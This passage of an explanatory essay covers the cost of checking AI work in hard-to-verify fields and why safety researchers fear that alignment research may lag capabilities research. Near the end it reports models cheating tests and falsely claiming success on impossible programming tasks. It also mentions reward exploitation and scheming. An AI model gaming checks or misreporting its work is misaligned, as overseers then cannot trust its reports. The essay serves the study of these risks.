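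Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and he expected AI to stop needing huge amounts of data soon afterwards. That would matter a great deal for abilities that are hard to check, because an AI that could learn good judgement from a few hundred expert opinions, as a trainee might, wouldn't need a cheap verifier to mark millions of attempts.

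### What a new check costs

Today's methods need many attempts, and the cost of judging them depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million graded attempts. The table shows what judging that many would cost at illustrative prices: a tenth of a cent per attempt for a program, two cents per call for a judge model, and $120 an hour for an expert who spends ten minutes on each attempt. The third row uses the fiction method that compares eight stories in pairs on 13 criteria, or about 45 comparisons per story.

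| Judge | Cost per attempt | Cost of 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Program | $0.001 | $5,300 |
| Judge model, one call | $0.02 | $106,000 |
| Judge model, pairwise on 13 criteria | $0.91 | $4.8 million |
| Human expert | $20 | $106 million |

The experts would also need almost 900,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work, so having people judge every attempt is impractical. A large developer could easily afford to use a judge model instead, even with thousands of times as many calls as there are attempts in a small experiment, but making the judge trustworthy is harder.

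Most of that work comes before training. Experts have to write criteria or reference answers, and someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Math and code needed much less of this because textbooks and competitions already supplied problems with answers, and programmers wrote tests. Having models draft the criteria saves some expert time, but a person usually still has to supply the reference answer.

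Some of the work also recurs, because developers need new human judgements and criteria whenever a model learns to exploit a rubric. Unlike a math verifier, which can stay the same for years, a judge of prose may need to be revised with each new model, so the total work is hard to predict.

Patel would probably consider this too pessimistic. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied pretraining between 2019 and 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That is encouraging, but pretraining data only has to be useful on average, while a reward has to stay accurate even as training pushes the model to exploit any flaws in it.

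Spending more money doesn't always make checking faster. A company could test a thousand diets at once and still have to wait years for the results. Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy, which eventually makes money or doesn't, but the results come too slowly and too rarely to provide much training. According to a summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* (2026), the medical problems with the most clinical value lack verifiable answers. New scientific concepts can take even longer to check. Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in an interview how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

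Which abilities improve first should therefore depend on their value as well as how easily they can be checked. Medical advice is expensive to judge, but many people want it, and OpenAI has already paid physicians to write criteria for judging it. Poetry might improve later, even if a panel of poets would cost less. Dubach concludes that a start-up can build a checkable training environment for a field that the large companies have ignored. If many start-ups do this, the lag will shorten even without any transfer from math.

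This kind of lag ends when someone decides the field is worth the expense, unlike a gap that exists because nobody can say which answers are right, however much they spend.

### Why safety researchers worry

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Many plans for safe AI rely on AI to do much of this work, because human researchers may be too few and too slow. If AI first becomes good at capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, it could produce stronger systems before anyone knows how to control them.

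Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In the fields that are easiest to evaluate, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only evaluate work by thinking and arguing about it.

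Capabilities research falls mostly into the first two groups, as does much alignment research, including experiments on whether models deceive their trainers. OpenAI's training against false claims is another example, since the company could count such claims and watch the rate fall. But alignment research also includes conceptual work, such as working out what could go wrong with a system nobody has built yet, or judging whether the evidence as a whole justifies releasing a model. Carlsmith expects this part to be the hardest for AI to automate.

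He is still fairly optimistic. Companies want AI that can do biology and plan products, so they have a commercial reason to solve the general problem of evaluating work that is hard to check. And AI that can run alignment experiments could test ways of evaluating conceptual work. He is more wary of waiting for skills to transfer from fields with exact scores. That might work but could require much more powerful models, which might be more likely to scheme (secretly pursue their own goals).

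Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, even about models that aren't scheming. In their view, the experimental work also depends on difficult judgements. A developer can't safely test whether a very powerful AI would cause a disaster if it had the chance, so researchers run substitute tests and must judge how much the results show. If a model learns from human approval of such judgements, the mistakes it keeps making will be the ones reviewers fail to notice. Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

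Their other concern is how to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that ten studies each produce a result twice as likely from a safe model. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The risk is then:

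$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

That is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high, even though none of the ten studies made a mistake in its own experiment. AI systems doing research may be especially likely to share such assumptions if they have the same weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for helping people supervise AI, such as having two models debate a question, don't handle this problem well.

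If Patel is right that AI research is mostly checkable, capabilities research will speed up and the conceptual part of alignment research could fall behind. If Wu is instead right that defining good measures is most of the work, capabilities research will run into some of the same difficulties, leaving more time for alignment research. Even then, as Carlsmith notes, the consequences of failure differ. A misjudged capabilities experiment usually wastes a training run, while a misjudged safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

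Current models provide only indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Those faults are fairly easy to catch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misreported its work much less often than its predecessor. This improvement shows that developers can train against dishonesty they know how to detect, but it can't show how models behave when a false conclusion would fool the reviewers too.

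Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants companies to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. Carlsmith also considers restraint important, because even a workable plan for automating alignment research needs time and investment.

Carlsmith proposes experiments that could show how serious the problem is, as do Bowkis and colleagues. For instance, researchers could take recent results in string theory that a model had not seen in training, and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Specialists would know the right answers, but these physicists would not. If the physicists usually reached the right conclusions, people could probably supervise some work that they can't judge unaided. If they often accepted convincing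 mistakes, more training on their approval would probably make the mistakes more convincing.
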